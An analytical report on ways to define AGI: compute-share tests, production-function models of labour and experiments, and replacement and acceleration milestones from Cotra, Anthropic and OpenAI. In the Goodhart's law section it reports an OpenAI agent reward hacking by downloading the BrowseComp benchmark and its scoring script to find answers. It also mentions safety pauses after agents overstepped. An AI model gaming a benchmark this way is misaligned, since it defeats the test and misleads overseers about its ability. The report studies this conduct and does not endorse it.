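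The most interesting defence of the compute-share test is that it gave the right result during the pause. The test is meant to identify whose judgement a laboratory relies on, and OpenAI was not relying on its most capable agents. If being a researcher includes being safe to leave alone with the equipment, these agents fell short. But people don't talk about human researchers this way. If a brilliant chemist kept breaking into neighbouring laboratories, her employer would take away her keys but still consider her a brilliant chemist. The compute share measures trust, which depends on good behaviour as well as ability, whereas AGI in nearly all its other senses is about ability alone.

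A more cautious defender could drop the claim that a high share is necessary and hold only that a share above one half is sufficient for AGI. This deals with the pause, but the definition could no longer be used to say that AGI has not arrived. It would also miss a laboratory that is afraid to run its AI researchers because they are so capable, which might be the laboratory outsiders most want to know about.

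### Goodhart's law

The failures so far have been accidental, but others would appear once people cared about compute share. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well when it becomes a target. A hospital that has to see every patient within four hours, for example, may send a nurse to greet people at the door and record them as seen. Waiting times are then a worse sign of how well the hospital works than they were before the target.

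The law applies to AI systems as well as institutions. OpenAI uses the term reward hacking for getting high rewards in training without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. The agent in the September incident tried something close to this. It was asked to identify a person from biographical clues, but its search tool kept returning irrelevant results. According to IANS, the agent guessed that the question might come from BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding obscure information online. It then downloaded the benchmark and its scoring script from a stored copy of the web and searched the questions for the answer. OpenAI's reward signal correctly penalised this, so the attempt failed. If a laboratory rewarded an AI researcher for using compute, the system might learn to run unnecessary experiments.

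A laboratory that wanted to announce AGI could raise its share in several ways. The cheapest is to have agents submit jobs that people have planned. Another is to fill idle chips with low-priority experiments chosen by agents. If the company with 100 units had another 35 idle and filled them this way, its share would rise from 31% to 52%. It would pay for a little more electricity but take no compute from its human researchers. This weakens one of the definition's main attractions, that a laboratory has to give up something valuable to raise its share.

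Other laboratories would want a lower compute share. A company might fear that AGI would bring stricter regulation, or have a contract whose terms changed once AGI arrived. It could lower its share without slowing its research. For example, it could require a person to click "approve" on every experiment an agent proposed and then credit the person. It could also class its agents as software tools, or have a contractor run them so that their compute appeared in the contractor's accounts.

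Reporting the compute share confidentially to governments, as Chan and colleagues suggested, would remove most of a company's reason to inflate it, because the company could not use the figure for publicity. But a company that feared regulation would have more reason to understate it. An outside auditor with access to the job logs could catch the idle-chip trick by checking which experiments anyone had looked at afterwards. The approval trick is harder to catch, because a person who approves an experiment might really have thought about it.

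### Counting only what AI researchers choose

The most natural repair is to count only compute that AI agents allocate at their own discretion. A laboratory could give an agent a budget, as it does a human team, and count what the agent spends on experiments of its own choosing. Compute spent on the 400 combinations that a person wrote down would still count as hers. If the agent also had to be free to change the question, the test would exclude architecture search too.

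This repair doesn't solve the problem of waste, because a careless agent can waste its whole budget at its own discretion. It doesn't solve the problem of the pause either, because an agent that isn't running can't exercise any discretion.

It also makes the share harder to measure, because ordinary job logs don't record whose idea an experiment was. An auditor could sample jobs, with larger jobs more likely to be picked, and trace each one through messages and notes to the decision that led to it. With 200 jobs and a share near one half, the sampling error would be about 7 percentage points either way, which is tolerable because the share may change by more than that in a year.

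Unclear cases are likely to cause more trouble than sampling error. Suppose an agent proposes an experiment, a person changes one setting and the agent runs it. If 45% of the compute clearly belongs to AI researchers, 40% clearly belongs to people and 15% is unclear in this way, the AI share could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, and a larger sample won't narrow that range. The auditor could check how often people reject proposals. People who reject one in three are making decisions, while those who reject one in five hundred probably aren't. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agents have learned to propose what people like.

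### Weighting compute by its results

A defender worried about waste could weight each group's compute by what it produced. In the two laboratories that each settled five questions a month, the careless agents would then get no more credit than the careful ones, and a group would get no credit for filling idle chips with pointless experiments.

Architecture search is again a difficult case because it produced a network close to the best of its time, and so would earn a good deal of credit. The auditor would have to subtract what a very simple method could have achieved with the same compute, as the comparison with random choice did. The learned controller would then get credit for about one percentage point of accuracy, which seems fair.

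That comparison was possible because both methods were measured by the same score on the same pictures. Most research in a laboratory has no common score. One experiment makes training 3% cheaper, another shows that a popular idea fails, and a third raises a question that leads to a useful result two years later. A released model combines dozens of such results, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The auditor would need a panel of experts to grade the research, probably after a long delay, and the experts would disagree with each other.

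A repair that starts by judging the quality of research also has a deeper problem, because it makes measuring compute largely unnecessary. Compute was attractive as a proxy for that judgement, which is hard to make directly. If a laboratory could reliably grade the research of its AI and human researchers, it could compare the grades instead.

### Asking who would get the next unit

The last repair asks whether the laboratory would give one more unit of compute to an AI researcher or a human one, instead of asking how its total compute is divided. This fits the argument from allocation well because it depends on the laboratory's current preferences rather than last year's budgets. Dismissing people wouldn't automatically change the answer, and careless agents wouldn't get the unit if the laboratory knew they were careless. In the case of the pause, the defender can ask who would get the unit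 if the safety restriction were lifted.

Taken literally, though, the question has no useful answer in a well-run laboratory, because the next unit of compute would do as much good in either group, whether AI researchers held 20% or 80% of the total. The question is more useful when asked about a larger block, such as a 10% increase. If the laboratory gave most of the increase to AI researchers while they held only a third of its existing compute, its old budgets were probably out of date.

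Whenever new chips arrive, laboratories choose how to divide them between people and AI agents. An auditor could record each division, which would give a figure based on real decisions and show a change of mind sooner than the overall share would. But there would be fewer observations, perhaps only a few large ones a year, and some would reflect what the new chips were good for. A laboratory could also mislead the auditor by giving one delivery to its agents and quietly moving older chips back to people.

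During a safety pause, new chips would go to people because of the restriction, just as the old ones did. The auditor would then have to ask managers what they would do without the restriction, and nobody could check their answers.

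## Why better AI researchers may use a smaller share of compute

The square-root calculation behind the line at one half treated AI researchers and human researchers as two groups that each turn compute into progress. It left out the compute needed to run the AI researchers. That compute comes from the same chips as the experiments, so a laboratory that runs more agents has less left for testing their ideas. The best way to divide the chips depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it can't, a laboratory may use a smaller share of its compute to run agents as they get better.

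### How labour and experiments combine

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The usual choice in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [wE^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

- R is research output.
- E is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, from people and AI together.
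- w is the weight on experiment compute, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution.

The elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing laboratory would raise its compute per researcher if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, the two inputs can replace each other fairly easily, while if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other. At exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so a simpler one, E^w × L^(1 − w), is used instead.

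If we start with one unit each of labour and compute, weighted equally, and increase only labour 100-fold, output rises about 30-fold at an elasticity of 2 and 10-fold at an elasticity of 1, but only 1.98-fold at 0.5. At 0.5, the formula reduces to 2/(1/E + 1/L), where E is compute and L is labour. It is as if each result required thinking that takes time 1/L, then an experiment that takes time 1/E. A hundred times the labour nearly eliminates the thinking time but doesn't shorten the experiment, so no amount of labour can more than double output.

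### The best share for running agents

The following calculation is original to this report. In it, a laboratory has one unit of compute, and its human staff supply one unit of labour. The laboratory uses a fraction r of its compute to run agents and the rest for experiments. Each unit of compute used for agents supplies t units of labour, so total labour is 1 + tr. At t = 1, the agents would need all of the compute to supply as much labour as the staff. At t = 100, they would need 1%.

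With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output is

R = 2 / [1/(1 − r) + 1/(1 + tr)]

Output is highest when moving a little more compute to the agents would gain exactly as much as it loses in experiments, which happens when t/(1 + tr)² = 1/(1 − r)². Taking square roots and solving for r gives

r = (√t − 1) / (t + √t)

| Labour per unit of running compute (t) | Share of compute running agents | Agents' share of labour | Running compute plus agents' experiments | Output |
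| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 16.7% | 40% | 50% | 1.11 |
| 5.8 | 17.2% | 50% | 59% | 1.17 |
| 25 | 13.3% | 77% | 80% | 1.44 |
| 100 | 8.2% | 89% | 90% | 1.67 |

Better agents make it more worthwhile to use compute to run them, but they also need less compute to do the same work. While labour is scarce, the laboratory devotes a larger share of its compute to running agents. Once experiments become the main constraint, it gains more by moving chips from agents to experiments. The share used to run agents peaks at about 17%, exactly when agents reach half of the labour, and then falls as they take over most of the rest.

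Suppose an auditor credits the AI researchers only with the compute used to run them, and credits the people with the compute used for all experiments. At t = 100 the AI researchers do 89% of the labour, but their share of compute is only 8%. By this count, the laboratory never has AGI, however good its AI researchers become.

An elasticity above 1 reverses this. At 2, the best running share is (t − 1)/t, which reaches one half at t = 2 and 99% at t = 100. At exactly 1, it is (t − 1)/(2t), which rises towards one half but never reaches it. With equal weights, then, a laboratory's best running share can pass one half if its elasticity is above 1, but not otherwise.

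Other weights move that boundary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of R&D spending in the wider economy. With that weight, the running share would pass one half at t = 1.5 and level off near 70%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* instead gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, so the running share could never exceed one third.

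If labour has a weight of 0.9 and the elasticity is 0.5, the running share reaches 50% at t = 1, peaks at 52%, returns to 50% at t = 4 and has fallen to 22% by t = 100. The laboratory would meet the compute-share test for AGI and later stop meeting it because its agents had improved.

Counting the agents' experiments changes the result. If agents get credit for experiments in proportion to their labour, their total share of compute is 1 − 1/√t. This rises with every improvement and passes one half at t = 4, when people still do 60% of the labour. It passes one half this early because only the agents' thinking uses chips. At other elasticities the share is 1 − 1/t^σ, which also rises with every improvement.

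That rescue works only if the agents chose their share of the experiments. At t = 100, the same laboratory would have a compute share of 90% if the agents chose those experiments, but only 8% if people did.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected data on each laboratory's compute, headcount and wages, and on the price of renting chips. Then they measured how much compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

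Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour, and laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew. A firm would do this if it could easily use compute in place of people.

But the amount of compute may be the wrong thing to count, because an experiment large enough to guide the design of a 2016 model would be tiny beside a 2024 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute that trains its models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. On this measure, laboratories seem to have spent a growing share of their money on compute because experiments became more expensive and they couldn't do without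 them. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates have opposite consequences for the compute-share test. In the calculation with equal weights, the running share passes one half at about t = 1.7 if the elasticity is 2.58, but if the elasticity is zero, the laboratory should never run an agent.

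Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | Using compute | Using near-frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for hidden common causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

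They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the right-hand column, but 0.89 is below 1 while the rest of its column is above 1. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be 1 or slightly more. Still, changing how chips are priced is enough to cast doubt on the claim that compute can replace labour.

The data on research compute are weaker still. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error by a constant factor would not distort the estimates, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both, especially the second, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Even the 2024 figure is a doubtful measure of experiments, because Epoch AI later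 estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They suggest giving teams at a laboratory random amounts of labour and compute, which would be the best test but expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

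The survey would be unlikely to settle the matter. With equal inputs and equal weights, doubling the number of researchers multiplies output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 1.41 at 1 and by 1.46 at 2. No manager can judge progress finely enough to tell these apart. The elasticities imply very different outputs only after a large change, such as a hundredfold rise in labour, which no manager has experienced.

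### The dispute over compute as a bottleneck

The elasticity became a subject of dispute because it affects whether a software intelligence explosion could happen, which is a larger question than how to define AGI. In such an explosion, AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI, and progress keeps accelerating without extra hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for compute-heavy experiments among the strongest objections to this idea.

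In Whitfill and Wu's model, if compute is fixed and the elasticity is below 1, research output has a ceiling, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Progress could then explode only if each advance made the next proportional advance easier to find. But human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling, and progress can explode even if ideas get somewhat harder to find.

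The ceiling is open to doubt because it depends on where a laboratory starts. The 1.98-fold gain assumed that labour and compute were in balance. If the laboratory began with 100 units of compute and one of labour, a hundredfold rise in labour would multiply output by about 50 at the same elasticity of 0.5. Laboratories may have been moving towards having more compute relative to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. But if useful experiments have to grow along with the models, a laboratory with more chips can't necessarily run more experiments.

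Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment. They can drop bad ideas before testing them, or learn from a small trial what others would need a large one to learn. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by multiplying the number of near-frontier experiments by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate. If a trial at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-scale one, the factor is 1,000. They keep the factor fixed because they assume AI systems extrapolate no better than people do.

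The results change greatly without that assumption, if agents that supply t times as much labour per unit of compute also make every experiment t times as informative. At t = 100 and an elasticity of 0.5, output then rises about 50-fold instead of 1.67-fold. The running share becomes (t − 1)/(2t), or 49.5%, which is still just below one half, because experiments no longer fall behind labour.

How much thinking can replace testing may depend on the field. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, pictures possible inventions as points on a landscape, where height is quality. If the heights are random, the only way to learn a point's height is to test it, so AI doesn't help. If the landscape has a hidden structure, a good thinker can find the high ground from a few measurements. Decades of successful theory suggest that AI research has some structure, but laboratories wouldn't spend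 billions on experiments if they could work everything out in advance.

Cunningham and colleagues also discuss findings that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. If an improvement works only in large models, agents restricted to small trials may miss it, however clever they are. Another possible explanation for the findings is that people looked for improvements that work at large scale because they expected to keep building larger models. A laboratory without new chips might look for different improvements.

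A laboratory may also be unable to use so much labour at once. Some steps in research have to wait for others, so the thousandth agent may have nothing useful to do even when there are plenty of chips for its experiments. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts need to consider both how quickly technology adds research effort and how quickly it improves our ability to use that effort in parallel.

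### Faster agents and more capable agents

So far, a better agent has meant one that supplies more labour per unit of compute. Agents can also get better by learning to do new tasks, which affects their share of compute differently.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. An agent is a robot that clears the low branches quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree, while a person is slower but can reach every apple. The fraction of apples left on the tree is

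p × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − p) × e^(−hx)

Here p is the fraction of apples within the robot's reach, x is spending on people and y is spending on agents. h and a are the speeds at which people and agents find apples, per unit of spending. The first term is the low apples that nobody has picked, and the second is the high ones, which only people can pick.

The laboratory should spend on agents first, because they are cheaper, and stop once the low apples are so sparse that a person would find more for the same money. That point is

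y = (1/a) × ln[p(a − h) / ((1 − p)h)]

Any budget beyond that amount goes to people. Suppose the budget is 1, people's speed is 1, and agents can reach half of the apples. If agents are 10 times as fast as people, they should get 22% of the budget. If they become 100 times as fast, they should get only 5%, because they finish the low branches sooner. But if they stay 10 times as fast and learn to reach 90% of the apples, they should get 44%. Doubling the budget without changing the agents halves their share.

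The model has no separate term for experiment compute, so these are shares of spending rather than compute. It shows that the share can fall without a shortage of chips, because agents can run out of problems they are able to solve.

Cunningham and Shetty found some evidence of this in early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model's training over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. He called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, a training method called Muon, invented by humans, cut the time by 21%. Two contributions from AI systems saved around 1% each.

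They estimate that an agent's work on such problems is worth between a week and a month of professional work, and running the agent twice does not double that value. Newer AI models can presumably solve harder problems, so the figures are out of date, but the pattern could repeat with each release. The model also leaves out two things that would raise the agents' share. A human discovery can create new easy problems for agents, and people working with agents may do better than either alone. METR (2026) lists the second as a limitation of its expenditure horizon, a measure of how well agents optimise that covers only agents working alone.

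Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, says that how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it can do, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds a similar distinction into a model of AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. The model assumes an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, which measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily labour can replace experiments.

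In this model, progress is limited by whichever lags, capability or efficiency. If capability lags, people are the bottleneck. When AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited running compute would multiply research output by no more than about six, because people would still have to do the other half. If efficiency lags, the laboratory has too little AI labour for the tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles, with capability measured by how far it raises the ceiling that human tasks impose. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for capability per doubling of effort. Efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since it was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in only 49% of the simulations, a figure the paper warns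 is not a probability. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so a shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even where the model predicts one.

Compute used to run agents does have one advantage as a measure, based on work by Cunningham and colleagues. If a laboratory buys the cheapest mix of inputs, the fraction of its spending that goes to each input equals the percentage by which 1% more of that input would raise research effort. A laboratory that spends 5% of its research budget on running agents must therefore expect 1% more agents to raise research effort by only 0.05%.

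Cunningham and colleagues' estimates give a reason to care about one half, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raised research effort by about 15%. They also estimate that one extra point has the same effect as having roughly 15% to 30% more agents. Multiplying that percentage by the share of all research spending, including salaries, that goes to running agents gives the rise in research effort. To reach 15%, the share would have to be at least one half on the higher estimate and about 100% on the lower one. One half might therefore be the lowest share at which progress could sustain its own acceleration. However, Cunningham and colleagues warn that their estimate of a point's effect combines two old studies of different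 tasks.

They found no public data on that share. They did find a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. A rise from 0.1% to 10%, for example, would fit equally well with an elasticity of 0.5, where the share has yet to peak, and an elasticity of 2, where it will keep rising past one half.

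## Definitions by replacing human researchers or speeding up research

A laboratory's agents can take over most of its research while their share of its compute barely changes or even falls. Other milestones depend on the research itself rather than compute. Replacement definitions depend on what would happen to research if people stopped doing it, while acceleration definitions depend on how much AI systems speed up AI progress by doing part of the research.

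### Taking away the people or the machines

In her AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR judges how automated an industry is by how much output it would lose if nobody could work in it. She notes that farming would lose all its output. Farms have far more machinery than they did in 1000 AD, but without people it would stand idle and everyone would starve.

Cotra applies the same idea to AI research and defines several milestones. To compare them, let B be a laboratory's rate of progress when people and agents work together, H its rate if the people worked alone, and A its rate if the agents worked alone.

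| Milestone | What Cotra requires | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | Research makes some progress without people, however slow | A > 0 |
| Parity | Losing the agents would slow progress more than losing the people | A > H |
| Full automation | Losing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25% | A > 0.75B |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | A > B |

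The definition of full automation applies to whichever company is leading and counts technical progress on relevant benchmarks. Cotra calls the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary". Her example of supremacy is chess, where a person paired with a computer can do no better than accept all of its moves.

If the people left, progress would fall by the fraction 1 − A/B. If the agents left instead, it would fall by 1 − H/B. These losses add up to 100% only if A + H = B, which means that people and agents neither help nor hinder each other. Otherwise, a 90% loss without the agents doesn't imply a 10% loss without the people. In farming, for example, people and machines help each other enormously. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without the machines, and they would fall by 100% without the people, so the two losses would add up to more than 190%.

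The losses can also add up to less than 100%. In a lab short of chips, either group might have enough good ideas to keep nearly all the chips busy, so losing the other would hardly matter.

Parity is a weaker condition than it sounds. If a laboratory's people alone would progress at 3% of the present rate and its agents alone at 4%, it has reached parity, even though losing its people would slow its progress by 96%. A laboratory could also reach parity without better agents if its staff forgot how to write code themselves. Cotra expects people to remain better at many important subtasks when parity arrives, so losing them would still do substantial damage.

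These milestones concern only research, but Cotra also applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. In a January 2026 essay, also in Planned Obsolescence, she proposes a related milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a population of AI systems that, with their robots and factories, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died.

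Cotra notes that this resembles a working definition of AGI from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. She tries to avoid the term AGI because she thinks it is easy to water down. People can claim that AGI has arrived by pointing to systems that are already fairly general and intelligent, but they can't claim that today's systems would survive without people.

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. AI systems that could run every power plant would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the plants and no robots were in place to take over. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug" because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation by more than a couple of years. The safety pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted only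 weeks, which fits her view. However, neither company yet had systems that could take over all of its research.

### Doing a researcher's job

OpenAI describes its research milestones as jobs. In October 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, Sam Altman spoke of "an intern-level AI research assistant" and, later, "a legitimate AI researcher". OpenAI has since defined the intern by the research tasks it can carry out under human direction, but without requiring a success rate or limiting how often a person may step in. OpenAI reports that its agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks, so a stricter rule about human help could change whether the company has reached the milestone.

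The automated AI researcher is less clearly defined. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision "to further progress on deep learning and alignment". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Fortune (2026) goes further than OpenAI's wording and describes a system that could set its own research questions. Human supervision could mean approving every question or only reading a monthly summary, and the latter would need a far more capable system.

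Both of OpenAI's milestones describe an ability. A laboratory could pass them without using the system, and a safety pause wouldn't undo them. They also don't require the system to be able to replace anyone, because an intern can be useful in a laboratory that couldn't function without its senior staff. OpenAI treats neither milestone as AGI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a replacement definition in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic can reach the policy's threshold for automated R&D in two ways, one of which is to have models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

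This definition also describes an ability, and its allowance for cost separates it from the compute-share test. An agent that costs 1.5 times as much as the person it could replace would meet Anthropic's cost condition even if a laboratory never gave it any compute. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* has a stricter cost condition. It uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, but requires the system to work at least as quickly and cheaply as a person.

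Whether a company qualifies also depends on which people the definition removes. Anthropic's condition covers research scientists and engineers, and Cotra's full automation covers members of technical staff. Hyperdimensional notes that OpenAI uses that title for both researchers and engineers. If a chief executive outside those groups reads the agents' reports each week and decides which ideas to pursue, the company could qualify while still relying on a person's research judgement. Adequacy is stricter because it excludes all human research work, whatever the person's job title.

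### Doubling the rate of progress

A laboratory could greatly accelerate its research while still needing its people. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's policy now covers this case by also counting "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as reaching its threshold.

Anthropic has to "observe or expect" that its models' overall capabilities will improve at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering rather than from more staff, more compute or general gains in productivity. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

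Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A laboratory that doubled its rate of progress would therefore increase its effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

The example implies a very large speed-up in research. If compute still grows threefold a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81/3 = 27, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a similar speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because of uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

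Cotra then works out how much extra labour this would take. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, progress grows with the square root of labour. With the same experiment compute, doubling algorithmic progress would take four times as much labour, and tripling it would take nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep growing to keep up the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that labour would need to be ten times as large after several months of faster progress. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

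Her estimate depends on that elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, with labour and compute in balance at the start, even unlimited labour can at most double research output. If algorithmic progress doubled along with it, a year would bring a ninefold gain in algorithms and a threefold gain in compute, or 27-fold in all. That equals a year and a half of baseline progress, which is below Anthropic's threshold. Under those assumptions, no improvement in agents' labour could double the rate of progress unless the agents also learned more from each experiment.

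Anthropic first set a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024 and has changed it several times since. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two, one for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically faster progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April after readers pointed out unclear wording, and in July settled how to treat progress that would have slowed without AI. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

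To illustrate the July revision, suppose a capability index rose by 12 points this year but would have risen by only 5 without advanced AI tools. AI has more than doubled the rate of progress. But if the index rose by 8 points a year before AI contributed significantly to research, 12 points is not enough, because Anthropic requires double both rates, which here means 16 points. Anthropic reasons that AI may only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, in which case progress could continue steadily instead of accelerating.

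That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. It would make less sense for a definition of AGI, because two laboratories could have equally good agents and only the one with easier problems left to solve would pass. Anthropic describes models that cross the threshold as "highly capable" rather than as AGI, and uses the threshold to decide matters such as security and outside review.

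### Two laboratories compared

Suppose two laboratories each improve their models by 100 units a year. In the dependent laboratory, agents write almost all of the code, launch the experiments and analyse the results, but people choose which ideas to test and help agents that get stuck. Research would stop without these people. In the independent laboratory, agents choose the experiments that use 55% of the experimental compute and could run the laboratory by themselves, but chips are so scarce that people could make nearly as much progress without the agents.

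| | Dependent laboratory | Independent laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress with people and agents | 100 | 100 |
| Progress with people alone | 40 | 90 |
| Progress with agents alone | 0 | 80 |
| Loss without people | 100% | 20% |
| Loss without agents | 60% | 10% |
| Speed-up from agents | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Cotra's adequacy | Fails | Passes |
| Cotra's parity | Fails | Fails |
| Cotra's full automation | Fails | Passes |
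| Anthropic's full substitution | Fails | Unclear |
| Anthropic's doubled progress | Passes | Fails |
| Compute-share test | Fails | Passes |

The table is based on the assumptions that people working alone would match Anthropic's baseline, that the faster trend seems likely to accelerate further, and that the auditor credits experiments to whoever chose them. The result for full substitution is unclear because Anthropic doesn't specify how much slower research may become. The agents alone would be 20% slower than the present laboratory but only 11% slower than the people alone.

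The independent laboratory also passes Cotra's test for full automation without having reached parity. She describes full automation as somewhat beyond parity. That order would hold if people and agents depended heavily on each other, but it may not hold when they compete for the same scarce chips.

Anthropic itself resembled the dependent laboratory in autumn 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed most of the speedup to AI, but also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model.

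Hyperdimensional describes a future closer to the independent laboratory, in which human researchers had already found most of the practical improvements. Automated researchers might then raise the yearly gain in efficiency from fourfold to 4.8-fold. The essay calls this a 20% acceleration, but in Anthropic's terms it would be 13%, because gains multiply from one year to the next. The difference is larger for an eightfold gain, which the essay describes as double the fourfold rate. Two years of fourfold gains multiply to sixteenfold, so an eightfold gain is only a year and a half of progress at that rate.

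The compute-share test and Cotra's full-automation test give the same result in both laboratories, but only because of who chooses the experiments. If the independent laboratory's managers let people choose the experiments again, the laboratory would fail the compute-share test but still pass Cotra's.

### The trouble with removing people

No laboratory will dismiss all its researchers to test whether AI systems can replace them. Cotra thinks adequacy in particular would be hard to notice, because nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could only just do it. She believes current agents would get stuck without people and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years.

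A replacement definition therefore needs a time period. Suppose agents kept up the normal pace for two weeks after the people left and then stopped for good. The loss would be zero over the first two weeks, 75% over eight weeks and 96% over a year. In a two-week test, the laboratory would meet Cotra's 25% standard for full automation of its research. But its agents could not sustain any progress, so in the long run it would not even have reached adequacy.

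The result would also depend on how much notice the people had before leaving. With six months' notice, they could write detailed plans and build tools for the agents. If they left overnight, the agents would be left with half-finished projects and missing passwords, and the test would partly measure how well the laboratory had kept its records.

A laboratory could run smaller experiments. It might pick twenty similar projects, withdraw the people from ten of them chosen at random for three months, and have a panel compare the results without knowing which projects had kept their people. This would give good evidence about whether agents can finish a project, but weaker evidence about whether they could choose the next one or keep the whole laboratory running, because people elsewhere would still set the company's priorities and repair shared equipment.

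Taking away the agents is easier, and safety pauses come close to doing it. But when OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools in September, it also stopped training and evaluating them, and its staff could presumably still use older models. Any slowdown would therefore have come partly from the halt in training, so it couldn't show how fast people would work without agents.

### The trouble with a baseline and a cause

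Under an acceleration definition, a laboratory can measure its current rate of progress without dismissing any researchers. However, it cannot observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. Anthropic's historical baseline helps, because the earlier rate actually happened, but somebody has to decide when AI began to contribute significantly. If AI had already made the baseline period 20% faster, the invented index would show a baseline of 9.6 points a year instead of 8. The threshold would rise from 16 points to 19.2, and the laboratory would cross it later or not at all.

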